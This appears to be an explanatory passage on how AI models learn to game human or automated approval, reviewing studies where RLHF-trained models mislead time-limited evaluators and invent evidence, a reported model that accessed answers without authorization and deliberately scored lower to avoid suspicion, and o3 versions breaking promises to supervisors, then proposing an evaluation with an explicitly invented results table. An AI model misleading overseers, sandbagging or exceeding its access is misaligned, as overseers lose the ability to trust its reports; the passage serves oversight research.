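Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, that tricks carry over from one approver to another. They distinguished three scores for an answer: whether it is correct, whether a person with limited time thinks it is correct, and the automatic reward it receives in training. They trained models only on the automatic reward, then asked people who had not taken part in the training to judge the answers.

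People had three minutes for each question about a long passage and ten minutes for each program. For the reading questions, the researchers trained one model against a reward model built for that task and another against a general model of human preferences. For programming, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

| Task and training reward | Wrong answers that people approved, before and after training | Mistaken judgements overall, before and after |
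|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' accuracy hardly changed. After training, the reading models argued for wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test that the human evaluators wrote. In one case, an evaluator accepted the trained model's program even though it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become careless.

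A later reanalysis by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, gives good reasons to doubt the reading results. It found that the reward models never saw the passages, and that the language model saw only the beginning, which wasn't enough to work out the answer for about 86% to 88% of questions. The language model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and the reward models could respond only to how convincing an argument sounded. The original study's first author told them that the human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the full text of the stories either.

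When Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model, a newer language model and complete passages, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the reward. They attribute the original hacking to the missing text, but in one of their own checks the newer model showed no hacking even with the shortened passages, though its accuracy stayed near chance. Each question had two possible answers, so a model that was guessing had little accuracy to lose.

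The programming result has held up better, though some doubt remains because the original code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun that experiment or the human evaluations, and they don't dispute that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people.

The correction is partly encouraging for assisted approval, because giving both the model and its approver the evidence made honest work a much better way to earn reward. A critic that quotes the relevant file to an overseer could have the same effect. The programming experiment shows the opposite risk, that a narrow check may teach the agent to satisfy that check and any similar checks other people use.

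### Models that reason about their graders

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects several more recent reports of models that work out what an AI grader will reward. Early training versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and adapted their output to it. Anthropic also described a model that gained unauthorized access to the right answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

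Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research also tested whether such reasoning affects behaviour. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other copy's implied the reverse. They then gave both copies a task that the models could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

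| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was far more sensitive to what it believed about the grader. This may not hold for the released model, which also had safety training, and the strength of the trend varied across other tests. But it suggests that approval gaming could move quickly when oversight improves. An agent that reasons about its grader could adjust as soon as it learned that the overseer now had a critic, whereas an agent that finds tricks by trial and error has to stumble on a new one after each improvement.

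### A test that would tell removal from relocation

To tell whether assistance removes approval gaming or moves it, researchers need to know which bad steps an assisted overseer approves, and why, as training continues. The table gives invented results for 1,000 proposed steps late in training, with each error counted once. Both versions of the critic have nearly eliminated the old tricks.

| Error | Overseer alone | Critic, gaming removed | Critic, gaming relocated |
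|---|---|---|---|
| Approves a bad step that uses an old trick | 300 | 20 | 20 |
| Approves a bad step that uses a new trick the critic misses | 0 | 10 | 180 |
| Approves a bad step because the critic misled them | 0 | 5 | 60 |
| Approves part of a multi-step hack | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| **All bad steps approved** | **310** | **45** | **310** |
| Rejects a good step because the critic misled them | 0 | 15 | 90 |

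A researcher who counted only old tricks would report the same success in both cases.

The counts need an evaluation that never influences training. Time-limited human reviewers aren't enough, because programs from a model trained on a different reward fooled Wen and colleagues' participants. For code, researchers could combine hidden tests, a comparison of the finished program's results with independent records, and experts who review a sample of steps without a time limit. They could also plant known faults to see how many the evaluation finds, but it would probably find fewer of the faults that arise in training. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on their own model's misleading programs.

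Researchers can trace an error to the agent or the critic by having the overseer score the same step again without the critique. If the overseer rejects a bad step alone but approves it after reading the critique, the critic caused the error. If the overseer approves it both times, the critic failed to help. To test a suspected multi-step hack, researchers can replace one of the agent's steps with an honest one and rerun the task. If replacing either of two steps alone makes the hack fail, the agent needed both.

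The test also has to increase optimization pressure on the agent and the critic separately. Researchers could save versions of both throughout training and match every agent with every critic. Kenton and colleagues did this with neighbouring versions, but a wider range would be more informative. If a late agent fools early critics but not late ones, the critics are keeping up with the agent. If it fools all of them, it has probably found an error the critics share. If late critics lower the scores of good steps from every agent, they have learned to exploit the overseer.

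The rate at which a judge's errors increase matters as well as their number. In experiments by Kenton and colleagues, a weak judge that read a critique and a rebuttal started out less accurate than a stronger judge that read only a critique, but the two got worse at a similar rate. The researchers suggest that this rate may matter more than the judge's initial accuracy for whether the solver stays accurate. An aid that leaves a few errors but keeps the judge's accuracy steady may therefore be safer than one that makes the judge nearly perfect at first but lets its accuracy decline.

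Even a good result covers only the pressure the researchers applied, and it is limited by how many steps they examine. If they check 300 random approved steps and find no bad ones, the true rate of bad steps could still be as high as about 1% at 95% confidence, or 1,000 in 100,000 approvals.
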